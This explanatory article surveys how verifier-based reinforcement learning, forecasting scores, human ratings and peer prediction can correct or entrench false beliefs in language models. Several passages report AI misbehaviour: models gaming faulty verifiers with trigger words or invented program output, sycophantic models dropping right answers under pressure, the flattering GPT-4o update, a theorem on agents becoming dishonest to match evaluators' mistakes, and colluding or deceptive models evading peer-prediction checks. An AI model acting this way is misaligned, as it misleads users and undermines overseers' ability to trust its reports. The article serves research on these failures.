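
A verifier can accept a wrong answer, as when tests miss a bug, or reject a right one, as when an answer key lists "0.5" but not "1/2". Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers it accepts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Youden's index, J = TPR − FPR, is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

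Rad and colleagues used J to work out how quickly a model learns to answer one question. Let p be the probability that the model's answer is wrong.

- The verifier accepts a share q = (1 − p) × TPR + p × FPR of all answers, so the marks have a standard deviation of σ = √[q(1 − q)].
- Right answers have an average advantage of (TPR − q)/σ, and wrong ones have (FPR − q)/σ. The gap between them is J/σ.
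- The algorithm changes the log odds of a wrong answer at a rate of −η × p(1 − p) × J/σ, where η is the learning rate. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when right and wrong answers are equally common, and vanishes when the model gives only one kind.
- A small change in the log odds changes p by p(1 − p) times as much.

Together, these steps give the law of motion

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)².

The table applies it to a model that is wrong half the time.

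| TPR | FPR | J | Rate of change in p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.125η |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.088η |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | +0.013η |

If J is positive, p falls towards zero however noisy the marks are, and if J is negative, training makes the model worse. This agrees with Bayes' rule, since acceptance is evidence that an answer is right only if TPR exceeds FPR. Rad and colleagues, who call the result "rate, not fate", tested it by training a model with 3 billion weights on Python problems and adding random errors to the marks. The model's accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

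Their rule of thumb is that training with J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with perfect marks. Their equation implies a greater slowdown late in training if the verifier rejects some right answers. With the verifier in the table's second row, going from 50% wrong to 1% wrong takes about 2.6 times as long as with a perfect verifier. When almost all answers are right, the few mistakes are hard to distinguish from the right answers that a noisy verifier has rejected.

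A firmly held false belief also slows learning. Even with a perfect verifier, a model that is wrong 99% of the time initially improves about 127 times more slowly than one that is wrong half the time. Reducing the error rate from 99% to 50% takes as long as reducing it from 50% to 1%.

### Errors that follow a pattern

The law of motion assumes that the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of systematic verifier errors, which a model can learn to exploit or avoid. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a perfect verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

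Random errors only delayed learning, as Rad and colleagues had predicted. Most systematic rejections of right answers also only delayed it, because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered the rejections. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic.

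When the verifier systematically accepted wrong numbers that were close enough to the right one, accuracy rose for a while and then levelled off below the level reached with the perfect verifier. After about 50 training steps, the verifier was accepting almost everything the models wrote, so the advantages were close to zero and learning stalled.

In other runs, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with "Certainly!" and then did the arithmetic as usual, mostly correctly, and accuracy again levelled off too low. When the word was "python", the model learned to write a Python program followed by an invented output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. One such response gave about −33.05 for the sum above, whose answer is 79.637.

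Someone looking only at J would not have been able to predict this collapse, because the faulty verifier still accepted every right answer, so TPR was 1 and J could never be negative. But wrong answers were no longer equally likely to pass, because those with the trigger word always did. Writing code therefore became more common, and once almost every answer contained code, the marks no longer depended on the arithmetic.

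To explain why the two words had such different effects, Egashira and colleagues calculated a "conditional advantage", the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would have if a perfect verifier marked them. It is positive if those answers are better than average and negative if they are worse. They then repeated the experiment with many short phrases as triggers. Phrases that were common at the start led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative, and usually to a plateau if it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before they did any harm.

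The verifier's initial error rate poorly predicted the results of training. In one comparison, one verifier accepted wrong numbers both above and below the right answer, while another accepted them on only one side. The one-sided verifier made fewer errors at the start but produced worse results, especially for OLMo, probably because the model learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

Occasional accurate grading can help. Using a perfect verifier in one of every ten steps was enough to rescue most of the runs that had plateaued, while the run that collapsed needed it in one of every two. Even with the perfect verifier, the models usually kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

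### What ordinary leaky tests did

Egashira and colleagues built these faults into the verifier on purpose. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied faults already present in MBPP, a popular set of basic Python problems. Each problem comes with about three tests, which some wrong programs pass. A later project, MBPP+, generated about 105 more tests per problem. Zhang trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 250 problems, using the original tests as the verifier in five runs and the larger set in five others. Zhang preregistered the main comparisons, committing to them publicly before the data existed.

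After 400 steps, the models trained on the original tests scored 0.2 percentage points lower on new problems than those trained on the larger set. The statistical upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points, half of what Zhang had decided in advance to treat as important. Both groups had improved by more than 2 points on new MBPP problems. During training, the original tests gave 8.4 points more reward than the larger set, which made the models look better.

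The leaks were concentrated in particular problems. Before training, Zhang had sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and flagged problems where some programs passed the original tests but failed the larger set. During training, 46% of the accepted programs for flagged problems failed the larger set, compared with 2% for problems that had looked clean in the sampling. Zhang examined all 2,821 accepted programs that failed the larger set. About 48% were actually wrong, and many of the others failed because the extra tests were faulty.

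The model doesn't seem to have learned to exploit the leaks. The share of accepted programs that were wrong stayed about the same throughout training, and the untrained model already made most of the same mistakes. Runs of 800 steps with two other small models also showed no increase in that share, though for one of them the test could have missed a modest increase.

These results are compatible with the collapse in the "python" run. A trigger word works on every question, so a model can score on all of them by learning one habit. But the mistakes that a weak test accepts on one problem may have little in common with those that pass on another. For the problem that leaked most, all 55 of the truly wrong programs were different. A stronger model might still find a trick that works on many problems, such as ending the program before the tests run. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or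 longer training.

### Answers that the model never tries

Even a perfect verifier can't reinforce an answer that the model never writes. Under the law of motion, a model that is wrong with probability 1 stays wrong forever. Rad and colleagues call this the support barrier. A prior that gives the truth zero probability causes a similar problem, except that here the truth has to appear among the model's own attempts.

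*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan et al., 2025) distinguishes the answers a model has any chance of giving, called its exact support, from those it can reach in practice. A language model normally gives every possible next token some probability, so few answers have a probability of exactly zero, but many are too unlikely to appear in practice. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering correctly, only about one in 1,250 groups of eight attempts will contain a correct answer. Testing also can't prove that an answer is impossible. After 8,192 failures in a row, one can be 95% confident only that the chance of success per attempt is below about 0.037%.

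An ideal form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) would work much like Bayes' rule. Wu and colleagues show that if training balances reward against staying close to the original model, the best solution multiplies the original model's odds of a correct answer by a constant. The probability of every correct answer rises by the same factor, so the model can still produce any correct answer it could produce before.

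Real training favors some correct methods over others. In Rad and colleagues' fuller analysis, which allows for several correct methods, the method most common at the start displaces the others. Wu and colleagues looked for such losses by giving models thousands of attempts at each question before and after RLVR. The table shows results for ProRL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on three kinds of puzzle.

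| Puzzle | One attempt, before → after | Many attempts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 12% → 96% | 100% → 100% (2,048 attempts) |
| Graph colouring with 20 points | 0% → 88% | 90% → 100% (4,096 attempts) |
| Counting animals' legs | 4% → 28% | 40% → 30% (1,024 attempts) |

In the first two puzzles, RLVR made rare correct answers common, which is what correcting a false belief requires. In the third, the model became more reliable on some questions but lost the ability to solve others. Across all the tasks, a later version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the original model had never solved but failed 175 that the original had solved at least once. Losses exceeded gains for every model that Wu and colleagues tested, though for some only by a few questions. Some of the original model's successes may have been lucky guesses, because most of the verifiers checked only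 the final answer.

Training on worked solutions can get around the barrier, because the model doesn't have to find the solutions itself. Wu and colleagues trained the same model on the same dataset with each method. On one set of science and maths problems, RLVR did better when the model had a single attempt at each problem (41% against 36%), but training on worked solutions did better when it had 256 (67% against 55%). However, someone has to supply the worked solutions, whereas RLVR needs only a way to check the model's answers.

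In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) investigated where in a model's reasoning alternative solutions disappear. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9 with either 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 or 5 − 9 + 4 × 7, which begin differently. A program can list every solution, so they knew which ones a model had stopped finding.

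Between steps 50 and 275 of one training run, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 5% to 29%, but the share of all solutions that it found in 320 attempts fell from 34% to 11%. Most of the change was in the first number and operation it chose. When Zhou and Li supplied these for a solution type that the model rarely started, its rate of completing that type rose from 1.8% to 21.2%, so it could still carry out many of the solutions it no longer attempted. Blending some of the model's weights with those from step 50 increased the share of solutions it found by 37%, with no loss of accuracy on a single attempt.

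### When several steps must be right together

A verifier that checks only the final answer gives no marks for individual steps. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, studied when a model can still learn the right steps. In their mathematical model, the system already has all the skills it needs and must learn which one to use at each step. The outcome depends on what they call the task-advantage ratio:

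P(accepted answer | the model uses this skill here) / P(accepted answer | it uses another skill here).

On average, training makes the skill more probable at that step if the ratio is above 1 and less probable if it is below 1. If the right skill keeps a clear advantage at every step, the number of training rounds needed grows no faster than the square of the number of steps. Such an advantage is plausible for ordinary reasoning problems, where a partly correct argument is more likely to reach the right answer than a completely wrong one.

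On some problems, partial progress earns no credit. Suppose a model sees a row of ones and minus ones and must multiply together a hidden selection of them. If it wrongly includes or omits even one position, its answer is right only half the time, no better than a guess. With 20 positions and a model that starts by choosing at random, making the correct choice at one position instead of the incorrect one multiplies the chance of a right answer by only about 1 + 1/524,288. Training time can therefore grow exponentially with the number of positions.

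A poor starting model can also settle on the wrong method. In a toy example, the prompt is either 1 or 2, with equal chances, and the model writes two more digits without using the prompt. It writes each digit as 1 with probability a, and otherwise as 2. The verifier always accepts 1, 1 but accepts 2, 2 only when the prompt is 1. An answer that starts with 1 passes with probability a, and one that starts with 2 passes with probability (1 − a)/2, so starting with 1 is better only if a is above 1/3.

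If the model starts with a 40% chance of writing 1 at each step (a = 0.4), answers that start with 1 pass 40% of the time and those that start with 2 pass 30% of the time, so training leads to 1, 1 and a perfect score. At a = 0.3, they pass 30% and 35% of the time, so training leads to 2, 2 and a success rate of only 50%. Barzilai and colleagues prove that the model stays there, even though the verifier never makes a mistake and the model started with a 9% chance of writing the perfect answer. Training favors 2 because a 1 at either step passes only if the other step is also 1, which happens too rarely at a = 0.3.

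### Forecasts and proper scoring rules

Unlike a sum, which can be checked against an answer key, a forecast of 70% can't be judged right or wrong from a single event. Xu et al. (2026) point out in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that about 30% of the events a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 70% don't happen.

Marking forecasts only as right or wrong encourages overconfidence. Suppose a model must answer yes or no about events that each have a 70% chance of happening. The outcomes reward "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, like a verifier with J = 0.4, so the model learns to always say yes. That is the best guess, but it hides the 30% chance of being wrong. If the model also states its confidence and the marks ignore it, claiming 99% gets the same reward as claiming 70%. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) warns that right-or-wrong rewards can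 therefore worsen calibration even while accuracy improves, and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) also predicts that they will produce overconfident models.

A proper scoring rule solves this in principle, because a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the probability it really believes. The best-known example is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is c, a forecast of f has an average cost of

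c(1 − f)² + (1 − c)f² = (f − c)² + c(1 − c).

For an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an average squared error of 0.21, and a forecast of 90% has an average of 0.25. The 70% forecast does better reliably only over many events, because the 90% forecast has the lower error whenever the event happens. It takes about 84 such events for the average difference to reach twice its standard error.

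A forecaster can lower its score by bringing its stated probability closer to what its evidence supports, which shrinks (f − c)², or by finding better evidence. Suppose a poll would split these 70% events into two equal groups, one with a 95% chance and the other with 45%. A forecaster that reads the poll and reports the right figure for each group lowers its average score from 0.21 to about 0.15. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains a forecasting agent that can use tools, shows that optimising a proper score minimises the combined loss from poor evidence and poor reporting. The same reward can therefore teach an agent both to investigate and to report what it has found.

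### What training on outcomes has achieved

Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* reports that the best AI forecasting systems are approaching the accuracy of superforecasters, the people with the strongest records in forecasting tournaments. The most successful systems had mostly combined general-purpose language models with searches for relevant information, without training the models specifically to forecast.

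Such training can make a small model competitive. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a model with 14 billion weights whose reward was the negative of its Brier score on questions from a prediction market. It matched or surpassed the accuracy of OpenAI's much stronger o1 and was much better calibrated. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this line of work has improved Brier scores by 5 to 10%. It also warns that long training can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, which suggests the model has stopped weighing evidence properly.

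Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) likewise report in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* that this kind of training makes calibration worse in practice, although in theory the Brier score should improve it. *AlphaBet* examines one possible cause, the step in GRPO that divides by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose a model gives two forecasts, 70% and 80%, for an event whose chance is 70%. If the event happens, 80% scores better. If it doesn't, 70% scores better, by a margin three times as large. Because of that larger margin, 70% has the better score on average. But when the group contains only two forecasts, dividing by the standard deviation gives the better one an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, whatever the margin. The 80% forecast then has an average advantage of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training favours it. The same calculation favours 90% over 80% and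 99% over 90%. With right-or-wrong marks, the division changes only how fast the model learns, but here it changes which forecast the model learns to give. Subtracting the average without dividing would preserve the incentive to say 70%.

The choice of scoring rule also affects what a model learns. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares models trained with five proper scoring rules. All five reward honest forecasts in the long run, yet the resulting models differed in accuracy, calibration and how much of the probability scale they used. With limited training, a model may still learn poorly from such a rule.

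For open-ended questions, such as who will win an election, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) found that the Brier score alone gave too little reward for finding the right answer. When a model has low confidence in its guess, being right barely changes its score, so the reward does little to encourage a search for better guesses. Adding a point for a correct answer raised accuracy further without making the Brier score worse. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so for any given answer the model still gets the highest expected score by reporting its confidence honestly.

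Good questions are also hard to obtain in large numbers. The project behind that result generated them automatically from news reports. *Curating the Future*, a later account of the same work, says that training on the raw questions made the model worse, while training on a carefully filtered set made it better. Xu et al. also warn that a model trained on questions about past events may already have read what happened, and can then score well by remembering the outcome instead of learning to forecast.

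Training on events that haven't happened yet avoids this problem. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system in which agents search for information, make forecasts about real events and learn from the outcomes as they arrive. After eight days of training, its developers tested each day's version of the model on the same 500 questions and found that accuracy had generally improved from day to day. The drawback is that the model can't learn from a forecast until the outcome is known, so a false belief about the next decade may go unchecked for ten years.

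## Correction by human feedback

A person can often object to a forecast long before its outcome is known. People correct AI systems by pointing out mistakes during a conversation and by rating answers. A developer can then use the ratings to train the model.

The value of a correction depends on what the person knows. Someone who says she prefers tea is the best authority on her own preference, but she may be wrong about when a tax form is due. A system that believes every correction will therefore replace some true beliefs with false ones.

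### Objections in conversation

Suppose a model is 90% sure of an answer, and users object to 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. An objection is six times as probable if the answer is wrong, so it raises the odds of an error from 1:9 to 6:9, a probability of 40%. The model should check its answer, but the answer is still more likely right than wrong. If the same user repeats the objection without a new argument, the odds should barely change, because people who object once tend to object again whether or not they are right.

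In *Comparing ChatGPT and GPT-4 performance in USMLE soft skill assessments* (2023), researchers asked both models "are you sure?" after each of their answers to 80 medical exam questions. ChatGPT changed 80% of its right answers and 87% of its wrong ones, so it was almost as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one. Its number of right answers fell from 50 to 24. GPT-4 changed none of its answers, including the 8 that were wrong, and kept its score of 72.

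Longer conversations give a user more chances to repeat a falsehood. The University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* describes tests of seven older models in conversations with repeated false statements. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to affirm the falsehoods and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven did worse on obscure topics, where training had presumably given them weaker beliefs. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement.

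Four of the models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, corrected all their errors when given a second chance. This is weak evidence of good judgement, because a model that reversed its verdict whenever it was challenged would also correct every error. DeepSeek-R1 also ranked the most persuadable under increasingly argumentative prompts, but mainly because it gave sarcastic answers that the researchers couldn't reliably interpret.

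A user can have this effect without arguing. Researchers writing in Stuff (2026) had models write true and false statements about films and books, then judge those statements in a separate conversation. Finally, the researchers mentioned the false ones as if they were true, for example by saying they loved a scene that doesn't exist. Models sometimes accepted claims they had already identified as false. According to RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, a follow-up nudge increased agreement with the false claim by 28 percent.

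Models can also go along with a falsehood when they know enough to reject it. *When Helpfulness Backfires* (2025) tested models that could match drugs' brand and generic names almost perfectly. The prompts asked for medical advice that made sense only if the two names meant different drugs. GPT-4o and GPT-4 complied in all 50 cases. When the prompt said they could refuse, GPT-4o refused 31 times and GPT-4 refused 32 times, but this permission had little effect on the Llama models. Newer models may resist all these kinds of pressure better.

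### Asking before acting

Users are usually right when they correct an AI about their own preferences, and the difficulty is getting the information to the AI in time. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk et al., 2026) compares agents that ask questions before they act with agents that receive feedback on their mistakes afterwards.

Suppose an agent performs T tasks and lacks the information to choose well in a share γ of them. The user's preferences change K times. Before each unclear task, the agent asks k questions, each of which divides the remaining possibilities evenly among m answers. It also updates its notes after the first mistake that follows each change. The expected number of mistakes is then at most a constant times

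K + γT / mᵏ.

With 1,000 tasks, 20% of them unclear, five preference changes, and two questions with four possible answers each, the expression equals 5 + 200/16 = 17.5. An agent that never asks questions keeps making mistakes on unclear tasks. An agent that ignores later corrections can keep making mistakes after a single preference change, because it has no reason to ask about a preference it thinks it knows.

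Liang and colleagues tested this with language models that played 40 people giving instructions to a household robot and 20 people shopping online. The agents learned each user's preferences and took a test without feedback. The researchers then changed the preferences, let the agents learn again and gave them a second test. The table shows the share of tasks the agents got right.

| Agent | Household, first test → second test | Shopping, first test → second test |
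|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% → 44.8% | 27.8% → 27.0% |
| Asks first only | 54.1% → 35.7% | 34.4% → 56.0% |
| Hears corrections only | 67.9% → 68.3% | 38.9% → 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% → 68.8% | 41.3% → 70.3% |

In the household tasks, the agent that only asked questions ended up performing worse than one with no memory. Once it had written a confident note, it stopped asking, so it never discovered that the note was out of date. Corrections given after the agent acted reached it whether or not it had doubts. Most of the final gain came from those corrections, while questions mainly prevented early mistakes. The simulated users knew their own preferences and reported them when asked, which real users don't always do.

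### Biases that behaviour can't reveal

Many systems learn what people want from their choices. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such a system can tell that a user's experience of the options is distorted.

Suppose a café is good on 40% of visits, but one customer remembers half of her bad visits as good. She experiences a good visit 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70% of the time. In general, if an option is good with probability μ, the customer experiences it as good with probability

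ν = uμ + v(1 − μ),

where u is the chance that she perceives a good outcome as good and v is the chance that she perceives a bad one as good. Both are fixed, whatever she already believes.

The biased customer's choices then follow exactly the same probabilities as those of an unbiased customer whose café really is good 70% of the time. The proof assumes that both customers start with the same prior and choose by Thompson sampling. Under these conditions, no method that uses only their choices can identify the biased customer more accurately than guessing, however many choices it has. In simulations with up to 800 choices, the classifiers that Biechy and colleagues trained were right 50% of the time.

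With confirmation bias, by contrast, the distortion depends on what the user believes. The user interprets good outcomes correctly, but the more she likes an option, the more likely she is to reinterpret its failures as successes. She can then settle permanently on an inferior option. After 1,000 rounds, simulated users with this bias had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones.

An observer can expose this bias by making the favoured option fail several times in a row. In one simulation, users began with a Beta(5,1) belief about the option, an estimated success rate of 83%. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user's estimate fell to 23%, below her estimates of 33% and 38% for the alternatives. A strongly biased user counted nearly every failure as a success, so her estimate rose to about 95%. An observer who initially thought the two types equally likely could then use the user's next choice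 to identify whether she was biased, and would be right about 95% of the time.

A gentler method makes the option fail only after the user has chosen it herself. It took 27 rounds, but unbiased users had an average of 9.6 failures, compared with 16.1 under the first method.

The simulated bias was extreme, and weaker biases are harder to detect. When the estimate was 83%, the biased user mistook a failure for a success more than 99.9% of the time. Forcing failures also doesn't help detect a fixed bias in a user who overlooks some successes but always recognises failures (v = 0). Nobody has yet shown whether observation alone can detect confirmation bias.

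Biechy and colleagues warn that 16 consecutive failures would drive real users away. They oppose fabricating outcomes and instead recommend low-stakes tests with the user's consent and genuine counter-evidence. Detecting a bias doesn't correct it, and a user who keeps returning to an option may be right about it.

### Training on ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns people's judgements into changes in a model's weights:

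1. A developer fine-tunes a model on good answers. OpenAI's description of its own process, quoted by Willison, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, begins with ideal responses written by people.
2. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a rater chooses the better one.
3. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score.
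4. Reinforcement learning makes answers with high scores more probable.

The reward model usually follows the Bradley-Terry formula,

P(rater chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If half the raters choose each answer, the scores are equal.

Collecting more ratings does not correct a false belief that most raters share. Suppose 60% of raters believe that people use only a tenth of their brains and choose the answer that agrees with this belief. The reward model that best fits these choices scores the false answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With 100 ratings, the standard error of the measured 60% is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. With 10,000 ratings it is 0.49 points, so the developer has measured the same mistaken opinion ten times more precisely.

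Majority voting makes the problem worse. A single rater chooses the false answer 60% of the time, but a majority of 100 raters chooses it about 97% of the time. On this question, the raters act as a verifier with a negative Youden's index, because they accept the false answer more often than the true one. Asking the model for a probability wouldn't help either. If the developer calculates the model's Brier score from the raters' verdicts, the model gets the best average score by giving the false claim a probability of 60%.

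Enough expert checks can reverse a model's incentive to give the false answer. Suppose ordinary raters choose the true answer 40% of the time, and experts who always choose it replace them in a share c of cases. The true answer wins with probability 0.4(1 − c) + c, and the false one with probability 0.6(1 − c). The model does better with the true answer once c exceeds one in six, provided it can't tell which cases the experts will judge.

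The developer also has to find the questions that need experts. If raters share a misconception on 1% of questions, checking 100 random questions has a 37% chance of missing every one of those misconceptions. Checking questions on which raters disagree would catch the 60% example, but not a falsehood that almost everyone believes.

### When a model learns its evaluators' mistakes

Even if every rating in training is correct, a model may learn to say what its evaluators would believe. Friedl and colleagues also prove a stronger result for ratings that contain errors. Let x be everything the model observes, Y the true answer and E the evaluator's verdict. The evaluator makes a learnable mistake if

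the most probable value of E given x ≠ the most probable value of Y given x.

In the brain example, a model may assign a 95% probability to the claim being false and a 60% probability to a rater marking it true. If the reward is 1 for matching the rater's verdict and 0 otherwise, answering "true" yields 0.6 on average and answering "false" yields 0.4. A model that maximises its reward will therefore answer "true" without believing it.

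According to the theorem, if evaluators make learnable mistakes during training, every "robustly capable" agent is dishonest. Such an agent gives the best-rewarded answer in every situation that training covers, and where evaluators make these mistakes, that is the answer they will believe. Random errors don't have this effect as long as the true verdict is still the most probable one. If an evaluator marks 30% of answers the wrong way at random, the true answer still gets a reward of 0.7 on average, and the false one 0.3.

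Greater capability can help or hurt, depending on whether the human ratings are correct. Friedl and colleagues show that if the evidence is enough to settle a question, a sufficiently capable agent's best guess is the truth, so correct ratings reward honesty. But a more capable agent is also better at predicting its evaluators' mistakes.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent makes a single decision, and its answer doesn't affect what the question is about.
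- The best policy changes when the environment changes. Even then, the theorem covers almost all such environments, with some exceptions.
- The agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and each question refers clearly to one of them.
- The agent observes its inputs correctly and gives a single best answer, with no stated probability.

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption of robust capability. A real model with limited training might learn the truth more easily than its evaluators' mistakes, and the theorem doesn't specify how capable a model must be before this changes. Even a model that predicts its evaluators' verdicts will give true answers to the questions they judge correctly.

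The result about perfect ratings also assumes that the training method doesn't favor any agent over another that performs equally well. A method that examined a model's internal activity could do so, and the theorem doesn't rule out that approach. Friedl and colleagues don't propose such a method.

### What raters notice about their own choices

RLHF treats a rater's choice as a report of a stable preference. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this assumption with 50 people who each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some choices, a new page showed the chosen answer with a request to explain the decision. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead.

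Raters failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 raters missed all four of theirs. One rater had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The page then swapped in an answer that described Lucifer as a planet, and the rater praised it as specific and accurate.

The experiment shows that a rater's explanation can be a poor guide to why they chose an answer. It doesn't show that 91% of ratings are wrong, because real rating systems don't swap the answers. The raters were also judging unfamiliar text and couldn't see the two answers side by side again. Some who didn't mention the swap gave reasons that matched their original choice, so they may have remembered it. The raters' choices agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

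Wu then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion weights on about 160,000 comparisons, after randomly reversing up to half the labels. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the smaller model's scores for preferred and rejected answers, while the larger model's gap halved at 33%. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy at predicting raters' preferences by only 0.9 percentage points.

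Random labeling errors do limited harm to a reward model's ranking of answers. If 80% of raters prefer an answer, the model's formula gives it a lead of log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Reversing 30% of the labels at random reduces the measured preference to 62% and cuts the lead by about two thirds, to 0.49, but the better answer still ranks first.

Rating errors do more damage when the two options are close. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Raters are probably least sure of their choices on the close pairs. The usual accuracy test also can't reveal a shared false belief, because the raters who wrote the test labels may hold it too.

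Replacing people with language models brings other problems. Wu calmly told 15 models that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false claim in 4 to 33% of cases. DeepSeek-R1 accepted it 1.5% of the time when its earlier reasoning was in the context and 52% when it had given only its choice. When a message instead said, without any new argument, that the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the median model switched in 91% of cases.

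Raters also judge answers by what they think the system can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the short road, and training on that preference may send an imperfect car over the edge. In the paper's human study, changing what raters believed about an agent's abilities changed their preferences. Developers could therefore improve ratings by telling raters accurately what a system can do.

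### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight in training to immediate signals such as the thumbs-up button. A thumbs-up records how someone feels right after reading an answer. A user told that a weak business plan is brilliant may press the button at once and discover the mistake a year later. Training then rewards the praise, because the feedback doesn't include what the user eventually learned.

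OpenAI made this diagnosis itself, without an experiment that isolated the cause. The case also concerned tone and encouragement more than factual errors. Still, it shows that approval didn't reliably indicate good advice in a product that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company said it would change its training techniques and system prompts to discourage flattery. Human feedback also exposed the problem, because users complained about the model's overall behavior, which a button under a single answer can't record.

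### Peer prediction

Peer prediction is a way to reward honest answers when nobody can check them. Economists and computer scientists first developed it for people, such as crowdsourcing workers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. One model, the source, answers a question. Another, the target, answers the same question separately. A third model, the expert, estimates how probable the target's answer is before and after seeing the source's. The source's score is

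log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

The score is positive if the source's answer made the target's answer easier to predict.

Suppose the answer to a question is equally likely to be yes or no, and the source and target each independently have an 80% chance of believing the right answer. Their beliefs agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. If the source says yes, an expert who expects honesty raises its probability that the target will say yes from 50% to 68%. The source scores log(0.68/0.5) ≈ 0.31 if the target says yes and log(0.32/0.5) ≈ −0.45 if it says no. The table shows the source's average score when the target is honest.

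| What the source does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Says what it believes | 0.07 |
| Gives no answer | 0 |
| Answers at random | −0.07 |
| Says the opposite of what it believes | −0.21 |

Honesty earns the highest reward here, even though the expert never learns the right answer. Qiu and colleagues prove more generally that if all the models share the same prior, no participant can gain by lying while the others are honest, and no other stable set of strategies earns a higher reward. They also prove that honesty is approximately stable when priors differ, if the models form a large sample from the same population.

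These guarantees cover one model deceiving alone and don't rule out collusion. If the source and target agree to say yes to everything, and the expert still expects honest answers, the source scores 0.31 every time, more than four times the honest average. If the expert discovers the agreement, the score falls to zero because the expert can predict every answer.

Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Training it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores then restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model that computed the scores had only 135 million weights. The same training with direct verdicts from a judge with 7 billion weights worked less well. In separate tests, direct judges did worse than guessing at spotting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still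 worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the expert's size.

Four copies of one model produced the answers for the training experiment, and only one copy was instructed to deceive. Most of the answers the expert had to predict were therefore honest, so the experiment provides little evidence about groups in which most members mislead.

Peer prediction also rewards a model for reporting what it believes, whether or not the belief is true. If every model has learned the same wrong opening hours for a museum, their answers agree, and the score gives them no incentive to correct the error.

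## Correction by other AI agents

Peer prediction can reward agents for honesty, but honest agents can still all be wrong. Whether a group does better than its members depends on how it combines their answers and on what each member knows that the others don't.

### Voting

Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 60% of the time. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

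10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

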